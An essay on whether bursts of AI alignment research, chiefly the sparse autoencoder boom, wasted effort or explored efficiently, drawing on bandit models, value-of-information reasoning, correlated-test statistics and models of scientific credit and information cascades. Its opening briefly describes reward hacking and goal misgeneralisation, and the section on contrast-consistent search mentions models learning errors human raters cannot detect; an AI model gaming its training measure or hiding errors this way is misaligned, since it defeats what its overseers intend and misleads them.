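# Did Booms in Alignment Methods Waste Effort or Explore Efficiently?

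## Bursts of alignment research and the two ways of judging them

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), emphasises a system's objectives rather than its capabilities and describes two common ways those objectives can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure used to train it but fails at what that measure was meant to represent. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun often runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin after someone has moved it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is also concerned that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Its funding programme for alignment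 research began in July 2025 with £15 million and has grown to £27 million.

Alignment research has had several booms (or bursts), in which a large share of researchers took up the same new method within one to three years. They later judged each method less favorably. Some people see these booms as wasteful bandwagons, and others see them as a quick way to find out what works. Choosing between the two views requires some knowledge of the methods.

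### The methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the agent trains to behave in ways that the reward model predicts people will prefer. The method only requires people to recognise good behaviour, which they can often do even when they can't demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. It also required little human feedback, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

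A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activations each produces, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without changing it. Probes are an old method and need little compute, and they matter to the booms mainly as a baseline, the simplest existing method for a task, against which researchers compare a new one.

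A steering vector alters a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a language model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a scaled-up copy of the difference while the model was continuing some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that steering is appealing because it usually takes less data than further training, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to run.

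Contrast-consistent search trains a probe for truth without any labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with each answer. They subtract the average "yes" activations from those of each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then search for a direction in the activations that gives each statement a probability of being true. The search uses no information about which statements are true, only the conditions that the two probabilities should add up to one and should not both be near a half. They avoided labels because human raters miss errors, so a model trained on their approval may learn to produce errors they cannot detect. They were betting that few things a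 model represents, apart from truth, would meet both conditions.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Single neurons are poor units for this study because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction spread over many neurons. An SAE is a small network that tries to separate these concepts by approximating the layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the approximation error and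 the total weight of the items used. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 items.

Researchers hope that each item in an SAE's dictionary is a concept. In a dictionary that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, item 556 is active mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the model's activations reduced the prediction of the letter "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's", more than any other prediction. A researcher using a probe picks the concept and supplies the labels, whereas an SAE produces thousands of unnamed items that the researcher has to identify afterwards. Not having to pick concepts in advance makes the method attractive, but it also makes the results hard to judge, because there is no list of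 the model's true concepts to check the dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had not found a satisfactory one.

### When the booms came

The RLHF line of research starts in June 2017 with Christiano and colleagues, though it had predecessors going back at least to 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach, using deep networks and tackling tasks much harder than earlier systems had learned from human judgements. The research grew gradually enough that "boom" describes only part of its growth. By late 2023, Ji and colleagues counted learning from feedback as one of the four areas of alignment research, alongside learning under changed conditions, assurance and governance.

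Contrast-consistent search was introduced in December 2022. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cited at least four follow-ups whose titles named the method or the paper that introduced it. This burst of work was small compared with what came next.

The SAE boom began in autumn 2023, with papers by Cunningham and colleagues in September and by Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, on 4 October. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in public use. Anthropic announced the work to general readers using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. When researchers amplified this feature, the model described its physical form as the bridge.

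By the end of that year, SAEs had been "a big focus" of recent work in the field, according to *Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop talk by Nanda (2024) on the evidence for them. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) called the wider family of sparse dictionary methods the most popular of its kind, and by March there was enough material for *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). These are insiders' impressions, not counts of researchers, but they agree, and some come from people who had worked on the method themselves.

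### The two readings

On the bandwagon reading, researchers, especially new ones, go where attention and mentors already are. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. Once many researchers have joined, most work on refinements. For SAEs these included ways to stop dictionary items from going permanently silent, new rules for how many items may be active at once, and versions trained on several models together. Each refinement may be a real improvement by the method's own measures without settling whether the method is useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written about a year and a half into the boom, criticizes SAE research for this, saying that most studies scored SAEs on proxy metrics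 such as reconstruction error and few compared them rigorously with standard baselines.

Meanwhile, other lines of work had too few people. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes at length Dan Hendrycks's criticism of Anthropic's focus on SAEs. He describes a technique "initially hailed as a breakthrough" that proved hard to make reliable. New methods often fall short, so on this reading the complaint is that a few teams with a good comparison could have found out that SAEs did, while the rest tried something else.

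The case for seeing the boom as efficient exploration begins with how little anyone knew in 2023. There was a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to work, and the potential benefits were large. Bricken and colleagues list what a good decomposition would allow, including watching a network for a particular concept and changing its behaviour in predictable ways. A small effort could not have settled whether these benefits were achievable. If one team's SAE disappoints, the fault may lie in the idea, the size of the dictionary, the training data or some detail of the code, and an outsider cannot tell which. Many teams trying many variants at once can rule out the explanations other than the idea itself, one after another. A field with three people on the problem might have needed a decade to do this, and the method would have stayed promising and unrefuted the whole time.

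The list of eight faults that Sharkey and colleagues drew up only fifteen months after the Anthropic paper supports this reading. The faults range from the cost of training to the assumption that concepts are directions at all, and the review concludes that, after considerable effort, the field plainly needs clearer concepts than superposition. The field learned something specific, but that doesn't settle whether the work was useful, and a defender of the bandwagon reading can fairly ask whether it took so many people to find eight faults.

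Much of the evidence is consistent with both wasted effort and efficient exploration. For example, two teams published the same basic method within weeks of each other. This was duplication if one result would have been enough, but useful replication if nobody would have trusted a single result. Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how much each additional test changed researchers' estimates and what those researchers would have done otherwise, which can't be learned by counting papers or variants.

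### What would count as waste

"Waste" should be defined independently of how things turned out. A boom was wasteful if, given what was known at the time, another feasible way to allocate the same people and money had a higher expected value.

Suppose a group can spend forty researcher-years (a researcher-year is one person working full time for a year) on a new method. There is a 10% chance that the method transforms the field, which is worth 1,000 units, and a 90% chance that it leaves only some lessons and software, worth 20. The expected value is 100 plus 18, or 118. If the best alternative is a safe project worth 80, the group should choose the new method, even though nine times in ten it will end up with only 20 units and some criticism. If the chance of success is 5% instead, the expected value drops to 69, and choosing the new method over the safe project is wasteful even if the method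 succeeds. Judging either decision by its result is what psychologists call outcome bias.

A method can disappoint without the effort spent on it having been wasted. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, come close to making this point in the best-known criticism of the SAE boom. They speculated in 2025 that the field was over-invested in SAEs, but they also wrote that the large investment had been most justified by the hope that SAEs would be transformative. As in the example, this was a big bet on a big prize, and whether it was sound depends on how likely the prize looked in 2023 and 2024.

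The disappointment with SAEs is itself disputed. agarriga thinks that giving up on them is an overcorrection. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results mostly concern acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, and that SAEs remain especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Both arguments are about what to do next, so they could be right even if the boom was too large.

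Read strictly, this definition makes almost everything count as wasteful, because a slightly better allocation nearly always exists. What matters is how much better it would have been. The definition also has to be applied to particular dates, since a boom can begin as a good bet and become wasteful partway through. Starting an SAE project in October 2023, when there were two encouraging papers and hardly any comparisons, was a different decision from starting one at the end of 2024, when Nanda was already giving a talk on the method's biggest problems.

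To apply the definition, one needs an account of what a boom is worth:

value of a boom = what was learned + direct uses + lasting tools and skills − value of the displaced work

What was learned includes negative results if they changed what researchers did next. Direct uses are practical tasks the method performs. For example, Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find faults in their own datasets. Lasting tools and skills are the software, data and trained people that stay useful after interest in the method has faded. These terms share no common unit, so they cannot be combined into a single figure. The account can still show which term an argument relies on, and arguments about booms often rely on one and ignore the rest.

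The subtracted term is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the same people and money would have done without the boom. Some of them would not have gone into alignment at all. A physics graduate who joined the field out of excitement over SAEs probably wouldn't have developed a rival alignment method otherwise, so the field lost little of that person's work, though mentoring them took someone's time. The field lost much more when an experienced researcher dropped a promising project to join in.

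The verdict on a boom also depends on whether it is compared with what researchers would otherwise have done or with what they could have done. Without SAEs, many interpretability researchers might have crowded into the next fashionable method, and the SAE boom may have been better than that. But it could still be wasteful by the definition above if a funder or a few senior researchers could realistically have arranged something better.

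## When concentrating researchers on one method is efficient

To judge whether researchers could have divided their effort better, we need a standard to compare their choices with. One such standard is how a single planner would assign every alignment researcher to a method if the planner cared only about how well the field as a whole does. In practice, researchers choose their own projects, partly with their careers in mind.

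### Slot machines and research projects

The planner has an explore–exploit problem, a choice between learning about uncertain options and using the one that now looks best. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a slot machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. With every pull, he earns something and learns a little about that lever. If he sticks to the lever that has paid best so far, he may never find a better one, but if he keeps trying the others, he wastes pulls on levers that are probably poor.

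In *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?*, the astrophysicist Hogg (2009) applies the model to scientists, who decide every morning whether to improve an orthodox theory or try a radical one. He adds that science is messier than the casino because there are far more levers than anyone has time to pull, their payoffs change with circumstances, and new ones keep appearing.

How much the gambler should explore depends on what he wants. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a trial of skin creams. In the first, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so the doctors want good results throughout the trial. In the second, a mediocre cream does no harm during testing, and all that matters is which cream the company finally sells. Each aim has its own measure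 of failure. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best arm:

cumulative regret = the sum, over all pulls, of (μ* − the average payoff of the arm pulled)

simple regret = μ* − the average payoff of the arm finally recommended

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict, because a strategy that guarantees smaller cumulative regret risks larger simple regret. A gambler who wants steady income soon all but stops pulling levers that look bad, so if an unlucky streak made the best lever look bad, he rarely finds out. Pulling all the levers equally often costs him income, but the expected gap between his final choice and the best lever shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls.

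Alignment research looks more like the cream trial. A mediocre interpretability method did little harm in 2024, provided the field knows which methods work by the time it has to rely on one. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) calls this the fixed-budget problem, in which the player has a set number of pulls and tries to maximize the chance of identifying the best arm at the end. This goal requires more exploration than earning steady reward does.

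The comparison has limits. Bubeck and colleagues also found that when the number of pulls is small or moderate, some strategies designed to maximize total reward make better final choices than sampling every option equally. Alignment may well be in that range, since it has few researchers and its experiments are slow. Some alignment methods, above all RLHF, are also already useful, so for part of the field, as in a hospital trial, results along the way matter as well as the final choice.

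### What a test is worth

A planner who is exploring also has to know when to stop. The value of a piece of information is how much having it improves the expected outcome of a decision. Information therefore has no value "if you will not change your decision", according to the Stanford lecture slides *Value-of-Information*.

Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing, while a safe project is worth 30. Without a test, the planner takes the safe project, since the method's expected value is only 20. A perfect test would let the planner adopt the method when it is good and take the safe project when it isn't, for an expected 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44. The test is therefore worth up to 14 units. Tests are worth most when the decision is close, and worth nothing when no result could change it. That would be the case here if the safe project were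 worth more than 100, or if there were no alternative, since the planner would then try the method anyway.

Health economists use this reasoning to choose between studies. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) describe how it would work for a cancer-screening programme. Analysts estimate the unknowns, such as how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it and what treatment costs, then work out which unknown is most likely to lead to a wrong decision about screening. If that is the test's sensitivity, the next study should measure it. Minelli and Baio note that the answer depends on modelling choices, such as whose costs to count. The calculation is harder in alignment, which has no agreed unit of benefit like medicine's quality-adjusted life year, so the principle is easier to apply there than the calculation itself.

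Under this principle, comparing SAEs with a simple baseline is a higher priority than another small reduction in reconstruction error. The reduction would still be worthwhile if people were blaming the method's failures on poor reconstruction, because it would test that explanation.

### A hundred researchers and five methods

A made-up example shows when the planner should concentrate researchers on one method. Suppose each researcher-year spent on a method has a 10% chance of settling whether the method is any good. The chance that n researcher-years all fail to settle it is 0.9^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n. That chance is 65% with ten researcher-years, 88% with twenty and 98.5% with forty. The hundredth researcher-year adds about three in a million to that chance.

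Now suppose the planner has 100 researchers for a year and five methods, each 20% likely to be good. With twenty researchers on each method, the chance of reaching a verdict on any one method is 0.88, so the planner finds 5 × 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.88 good methods on average. With all 100 on one method, a verdict is practically certain, but the method is probably bad, so the average is 0.20.

If the field needs only one working method, the even spread has a 62% chance of finding at least one, compared with 20% for the single method, assuming that the methods succeed or fail independently. But one may not be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, criticise the search for a single dependable technique and prefer several layers of protection. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases.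 If they always fail together, the ten protect no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They would therefore often give priority to techniques that fail differently, even somewhat less reliable ones. The possible need for several methods is another reason to spread out, because the even spread has a 21% chance of finding two or more good methods, while a single method cannot provide more than one.

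The result reverses if researchers have to build tools before they can test a method. Suppose the tools for each method take 60 researcher-years to build. Twenty people on each of five methods would then find nothing in a year, because no group would finish its tools. A hundred people on one method could spend 60 researcher-years on tools and 40 on testing, and would find 0.20 good methods on average, as before.

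Sixty researcher-years of tools per method is an extreme figure. If each method needs only 15, an even spread leaves five researcher-years to test each method and finds 0.41. Dropping one method and giving each of the other four 25 researcher-years is better, at 0.52. So a moderate amount of tool-building is a reason to pursue somewhat fewer methods, and only a very large amount justifies pursuing a single method. If the same 60 researcher-years of tools serve all five methods, however, the planner should have everyone build them together and then split the remaining 40 researcher-years evenly among the methods, which finds 0.57.

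Methods are seldom equally promising, and the favourite should get more researchers than the others, but not nearly all of them. Suppose one method has a 40% chance of being good and the other four have 15% each. The planner should keep adding people to a method until one more would do as much good elsewhere. That happens with about 28 researchers on the favourite and 18 on each of the others. Under these assumptions, a method that is twice as likely to be good as another should get about seven more researchers, rather than twice as many. Even a method ten times as promising as each of four rivals would get only about 37 of the 100 researchers.

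But if a near deadline leaves time for only ten researcher-years before the field must choose, all ten should go to the 40% favourite, because the tenth still adds slightly more there than the first would on a 15% method. Concentrating finds 0.26 good methods on average, against 0.19 for spending two researcher-years on each method. If the methods were equally promising, an even spread would still find more, so the deadline alone would not justify concentrating.

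| Situation | Spread evenly over five methods | All on one method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years, equal odds, no start-up cost | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Each method first needs 15 researcher-years of tools | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Each method first needs 60 researcher-years of tools | 0 | 0.20 |
| All methods share the same 60 researcher-years of tools | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| One method at 40%, four at 15%, no start-up cost | 0.88 | 0.40 |
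| The same unequal odds, but only 10 researcher-years | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The figures are the average number of good methods found, and "all on one" means the favourite where there is one. They don't account for the planner dropping methods in stages as results come in, which is possible over a longer horizon but mostly not when the deadline is near. Some evidence from AI systems that do research suggests that the time left should affect the plan. *PrimeScientist* (2026) presents a system that divides a limited computing budget among research directions. The system did better when it adapted its exploration to the remaining budget than when it followed a fixed policy.

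The example also oversimplifies by assuming that a researcher-year either settles the question or provides no information. In practice, a year of failure is weak evidence against a method. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who invents approaches, each valid or flawed, without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard. Suppose an approach starts with a 50% chance of being valid. If the problem is easy and a valid approach has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, twenty years without success lower the chance that the approach is valid to 11%. If the problem is hard and a valid approach has only a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the same twenty years lower that chance only to 40%.

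Wu shows that when the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, the best policy alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. If the solver knew the difficulty, they would never return to an abandoned approach. Failures on one approach also suggest that the whole problem is hard, which makes the alternatives look less promising too. So a disappointing year with SAEs might mean that SAEs are a bad idea, or that neural networks are hard to explain by any method. Researchers who are all working on SAEs can't easily tell which.

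### How shared mistakes shrink a crowd

So far we have assumed that each test is independent of the others, which is unlikely in a boom. Teams that train SAEs with the same code on the same model, and score them by the same measure, can all make the same mistake.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this costs. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper about repeated attempts by AI models at the same problem, derives it in a few lines. Take n tests that each succeed with probability s, with correlation r between any two. The variance of the number of successes contains one term of s(1 − s) for each test and one term of r × s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

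s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The bracket would equal one if the tests were independent. The correlated tests therefore measure the average only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests would.

With r = 0.2, 100 tests count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent tests. In the earlier example, replacing 100 with 4.8 lowers the chance of a verdict from near certainty to about 40%. Five tests count as 2.8 and give a chance of about 25%, so the other 95 tests add only about 15 percentage points. However many tests researchers run, they can't count as more than 1/r independent tests, which is 5 here.

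Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine AI models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. These were language models, not research teams, but their errors were correlated even though they came from different companies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that the value of each additional source for making decisions can also fall very quickly when sources depend on one another.

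However, the formula comes from statistics, where it describes the average of correlated measurements, and a verdict on a research method isn't an average. Even in statistics, how much information correlated data holds depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data held as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

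How the tests come to resemble one another also matters. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a crowd in which, with some probability, everyone copies a single vote, and otherwise everyone votes independently. The formula caps the effective size of this crowd, yet its majority verdict keeps getting more sensitive to the evidence as the crowd grows. If the hundred tests all copy one result 20% of the time and are otherwise independent, the correlation is still 0.2, but the chance of a verdict is 82%.

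Suppose instead that there is a 64% chance that the tools everyone shares cannot answer the question at all, and that otherwise each test has a 28% chance of answering it. The average chance per test is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.2, but a hundred tests now have only a 36% chance of producing an answer. The 40% figure is therefore close to the result when a shared limitation can block every test at once. This is a real risk for SAE research. If every team scores its SAE by reconstruction error, they won't find out whether SAEs beat a linear probe, however many teams there are. One team that runs that comparison would add more than another fifty that don't.

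### Whether researchers stack

All of this arithmetic assumes that twenty people working for one year accomplish as much as one person working for twenty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, argues that this mostly isn't true of alignment researchers. In his term, researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thinks alignment researchers mostly don't stack, because people with the vision and drive to lead set out in new directions. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders, gain nothing from each other's research programmes, and newer leaders haven't sped up either of them. He thinks support staff and a like-minded colleague or two might make one leader twice as fast. Soares reports that he tried several ways of getting leading researchers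 to work in one direction, without success.

He doesn't blame the researchers, and he thinks many fields grow this way, but he worries that adding leaders may not save time. If every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, the solution would still come no sooner than 30 years after the first leader started.

The replies to Soares mostly dispute his assumption that each approach needs a fixed 30 years. If the time needed is random, spreading researchers across approaches can work as well as putting them all on one. One commenter noted that if the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, the first of n independent approaches succeeds after 30/n years on average, the same as if everyone had worked on one approach. With five approaches, that is six years. Another commenter agreed but noted that Soares is still right if every approach has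 a minimum time. With a minimum of 20 years and a random remainder that averages 10, five approaches would need 22 years on average, and a hundred would still need just over 20.

Other critics doubted the observation. One said that several groups do work on the same problems in mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check), and added that a leader who fails for years to recruit anyone may have an unproductive idea. Another blamed the culture of the online forums where much of this research appears, which he thought rewards people for reinventing concepts that an academic journal would make them build on. When someone cited great projects that had massed talent on one problem, a sceptic answered that people remember the Apollo programme but forget projects that failed after a great deal of effort, such as the X-33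 spaceplane and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

Soares's examples are all people who start research programmes, whereas a boom consists mainly of people who join one. The SAE boom is therefore not a direct counterexample to his claim, but it does show that many alignment researchers will work on the same method. Whether this helps them finish sooner depends on the kind of work. In a companion post, *a note about differential technological development*, Soares separates work that many people can do in parallel from work that has to happen in sequence. Observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel, and finding the right concepts is mostly sequential. His clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people using transparency tools to study an artificial mind, which is close to what SAE researchers hoped to do. Teams can easily divide up the work of training SAEs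 of different sizes and testing them on different tasks. Deciding whether a "concept" is a direction in a model's activations at all may be harder to divide, so many researchers could finish the training and testing without getting far on that question.

### When concentration pays

The planner needs a positive reason to put most of a field on one method, and the example supplies two:

- Testing the method at all takes a large share of the available people, because they must first build tools that would be of little use for its rivals.
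- One method looks much more promising than the others, and only a few researcher-years remain before the field has to choose.

Either reason justifies a boom only if some further conditions hold:

- The people who join late can still speed things up, because the work divides into parts that teams can do at the same time.
- The teams differ enough in their code, models and measures of success that no single mistake or blind spot can spoil all the tests.
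- One good method would be enough for now, so that the field can afford to learn nothing about the others.
- The verdict could change what researchers do next, and would come early enough for them to act on it.
- Most of the researchers move on once they have the verdict.

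## Whether researchers choosing for themselves spread out well

Alignment researchers choose their own projects, with some influence from funders and employers but no central planner. If their choices are already close to what a planner would want, trying to correct a boom would achieve little.

### Credit for being first

Good judgement alone doesn't spread researchers across competing theories. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that one morning in 1787 the old phlogiston theory of burning had a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the two numbers. If every chemist works on the theory more likely to be true, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the result. At any given time, nobody is working on the other theory, though it has almost an even chance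 of being right.

Kitcher argued that scientists can spread out because they also want credit, which is easier to win where there are fewer competitors. Suppose ten chemists choose between a theory with a 60% chance of being right and a rival with a 40% chance, and a prize will go to a randomly chosen person among those working on the right theory. If all ten work on the favourite, each has a 6% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to the rival would have a 40% chance. People keep switching until six work on the favourite and four on the rival, when everyone's chance is 10%. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and a close runner-up gets almost none. He argued that the rule divides effort among research programmes to society's benefit.

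The division isn't perfect. Too many people choose the favourite, because a newcomer to a busy method mostly takes chances of credit away from the people already there and adds little to the chance that somebody succeeds. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, a 40% favourite and four 15% methods, about 47 people would choose the favourite if everyone on a successful method were equally likely to get the credit, while the planner would put only 28 there. The loss is small, though. The credit-seekers would find 0.85 good methods on average, compared with 0.89 for the planner and 0.40 if everyone worked on the favourite.

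Unfair credit can fix this. Famous scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which sociologists call the "Matthew effect". Suppose the most famous person to succeed takes all the credit. An unknown researcher then gets credit only if everyone better known on the same problem has failed, so their expected credit equals the chance of success they add, which is what the planner wants them to consider. According to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), Kleinberg and Oren (2011) found that the Matthew effect can support an efficient spread of researchers. But they also found that in many cases the credit system has too few adjustable parts to produce the best allocation.

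Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Kitcher and Strevens implicitly assume that findings will replicate. If the first person to report a result gets the prestige and the second gets little, few people will check it. Comparing another team's alignment method with a linear probe probably also earns little credit, unless the result is startling. So credit could spread researchers across methods quite well and still leave too few testing whether any of the methods work.

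### A race that some people should skip

Kitcher's chemists pay nothing to switch theories. In the model that Bergstrom and colleagues built, joining a race to solve a big new problem costs something, and researchers can stay out and carry on with their usual work. Researcher i's expected payoff from joining is

V·h_i/H − h_i·x·d/H − F

where

- V is the credit that the first person to solve the problem receives, while the others receive nothing;
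- h_i is the researcher's scientific capital, which covers ability, money, equipment and contacts;
- H is the total scientific capital of everyone in the race, including researcher i;
- d is the difficulty of the problem;
- x is the value of the usual work that a researcher gives up, per unit of capital and per unit of time;
- F is the one-off cost of entering, such as the time it takes to learn a new technique.

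The formula assumes that a researcher's chance of solving the problem in the next moment is proportional to h_i/d, however long they have been trying. The race therefore lasts d/H on average, and researcher i wins it with probability h_i/H. So the first term is the expected credit, and the second is the value of the work the researcher expects to miss.

Bergstrom and colleagues' example has three experts on ancient languages who could try to decode symbols found in an Australian cave. Alice has capital 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. These are the payoffs:

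| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol | Expected time to solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6 | 1 | – | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.71 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.89 | −0.05 | −0.84 | 0.26 |

Alice always enters. Either Bob or Carol would gain by joining her, but each would lose if the other also entered. Bergstrom and colleagues expect Bob to enter, since he would gain more than Carol as the second entrant and lose less if both entered by mistake.

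Bob's payoff of 1 comes out of credit that Alice would otherwise have won, so it doesn't show whether his entry benefits society. His entry shortens the expected wait from 0.50 to 0.33, but society bears the entry cost of 4, if it values that cost as Bob does. The usual work that the group gives up comes to 5 whoever enters, since a larger group works for a shorter time. Bob's entry is therefore worthwhile only if having the solution one unit of time earlier is worth more than 4 ÷ (1/6) = 24, ignoring any discount for later benefits. By the same calculation, Carol's entry would be worthwhile only if a unit of time were worth more than 57. So if a unit is worth 10, Bob's entry is waste, and if it is worth 80, Carol should join but won't. If it is worth between 24 and 57, the three researchers make the best choices for society without a planner.

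In alignment, the same group of researchers can therefore be too large or too small, depending on how much it matters to have a working method a year sooner. None of them considers this when choosing what to work on. People who disagree about how soon they will need a working method will also disagree about whether a given boom was too big.

Small changes to the example suggest how booms can grow. If someone releases software that lowers the entry cost from 4 to 3, all three enter. Suppose instead that the cost stays at 4 but Carol is new to the field and has no other work to give up, so her x is 0. She would then gain 0.21 by joining Alice and Bob, but her entry would push Bob's payoff below zero. The only stable outcome is that Alice and Carol enter and Bob stays out. This may be good for society, since Bob carries on with his other work. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that only researchers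 with the most scientific capital will pursue a big problem, but this depends on newcomers having enough to lose by joining.

Publishing results early can also change who takes part. In another of their examples, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, race to explain how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. The first stage, finding the mutations responsible, earns credit of 60 and costs 1 to enter. The second, working out how the mutations act, earns 30 and costs 6. If they publish each stage as they finish it, Elton, who has less capital, drops out after the first. If only the complete answer earned credit, both would stay to the end. Although they would duplicate each other's work on the first stage, the formulas give an average wait of 2.3 units of time for the complete answer, compared with 2.4 when they publish in stages. An alignment boom could have the same problem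 if the first demonstration of a method earns most of the credit, while finding out whether the method is useful is slow and earns little.

### Following other people's choices

All of this assumes that researchers know how promising each method is, but in practice they judge a method partly by who has already taken it up. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can lead sensible people to make the same mistake, through what economists call an information cascade. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) illustrates this with people drawing marbles from a bag, and it works the same way with researchers.

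Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe decide in turn whether to join a new method that is as likely to be good as bad. Each has run their own pilot study, which gives the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier people chose but not the results of those people's pilots, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own pilot. Ana's and Ben's pilots are both positive, so they join. Chloe's is negative, but she can work out from their choices that the other two were positive. Two positive pilots and one negative make the method 67% likely to be good, so she joins as well.

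Chloe would have joined whatever her pilot found, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after. If the method is bad, Ana's and Ben's pilots will both mislead them one time in nine. Allowing for cases in which the first few people disagree, there is a 20% chance that everyone from some point on joins a bad method, and a longer queue doesn't reduce it. A hundred people who pooled their pilot results would almost never make this mistake.

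A bandwagon isn't evidence that the people on it were careless or excitable, since nobody in the example is. Real people are somewhat less prone to cascades than the theory predicts. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory versions do fail to use all the information they have, but some people trust their own evidence over the crowd's choices, and those who choose later can learn from what they do. A cascade will also eventually break if there is a chance that somebody gets evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone else's choices.

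Unlike people in the queue, researchers publish their results. SAE researchers published a great deal, so someone who arrived in 2024 could read their findings as well as see who had joined. But few of those papers compared SAEs with standard baselines, so a newcomer who wanted to know whether SAEs were *useful* may have had little evidence except the choices of people they respected. A cascade could still have formed on that question.

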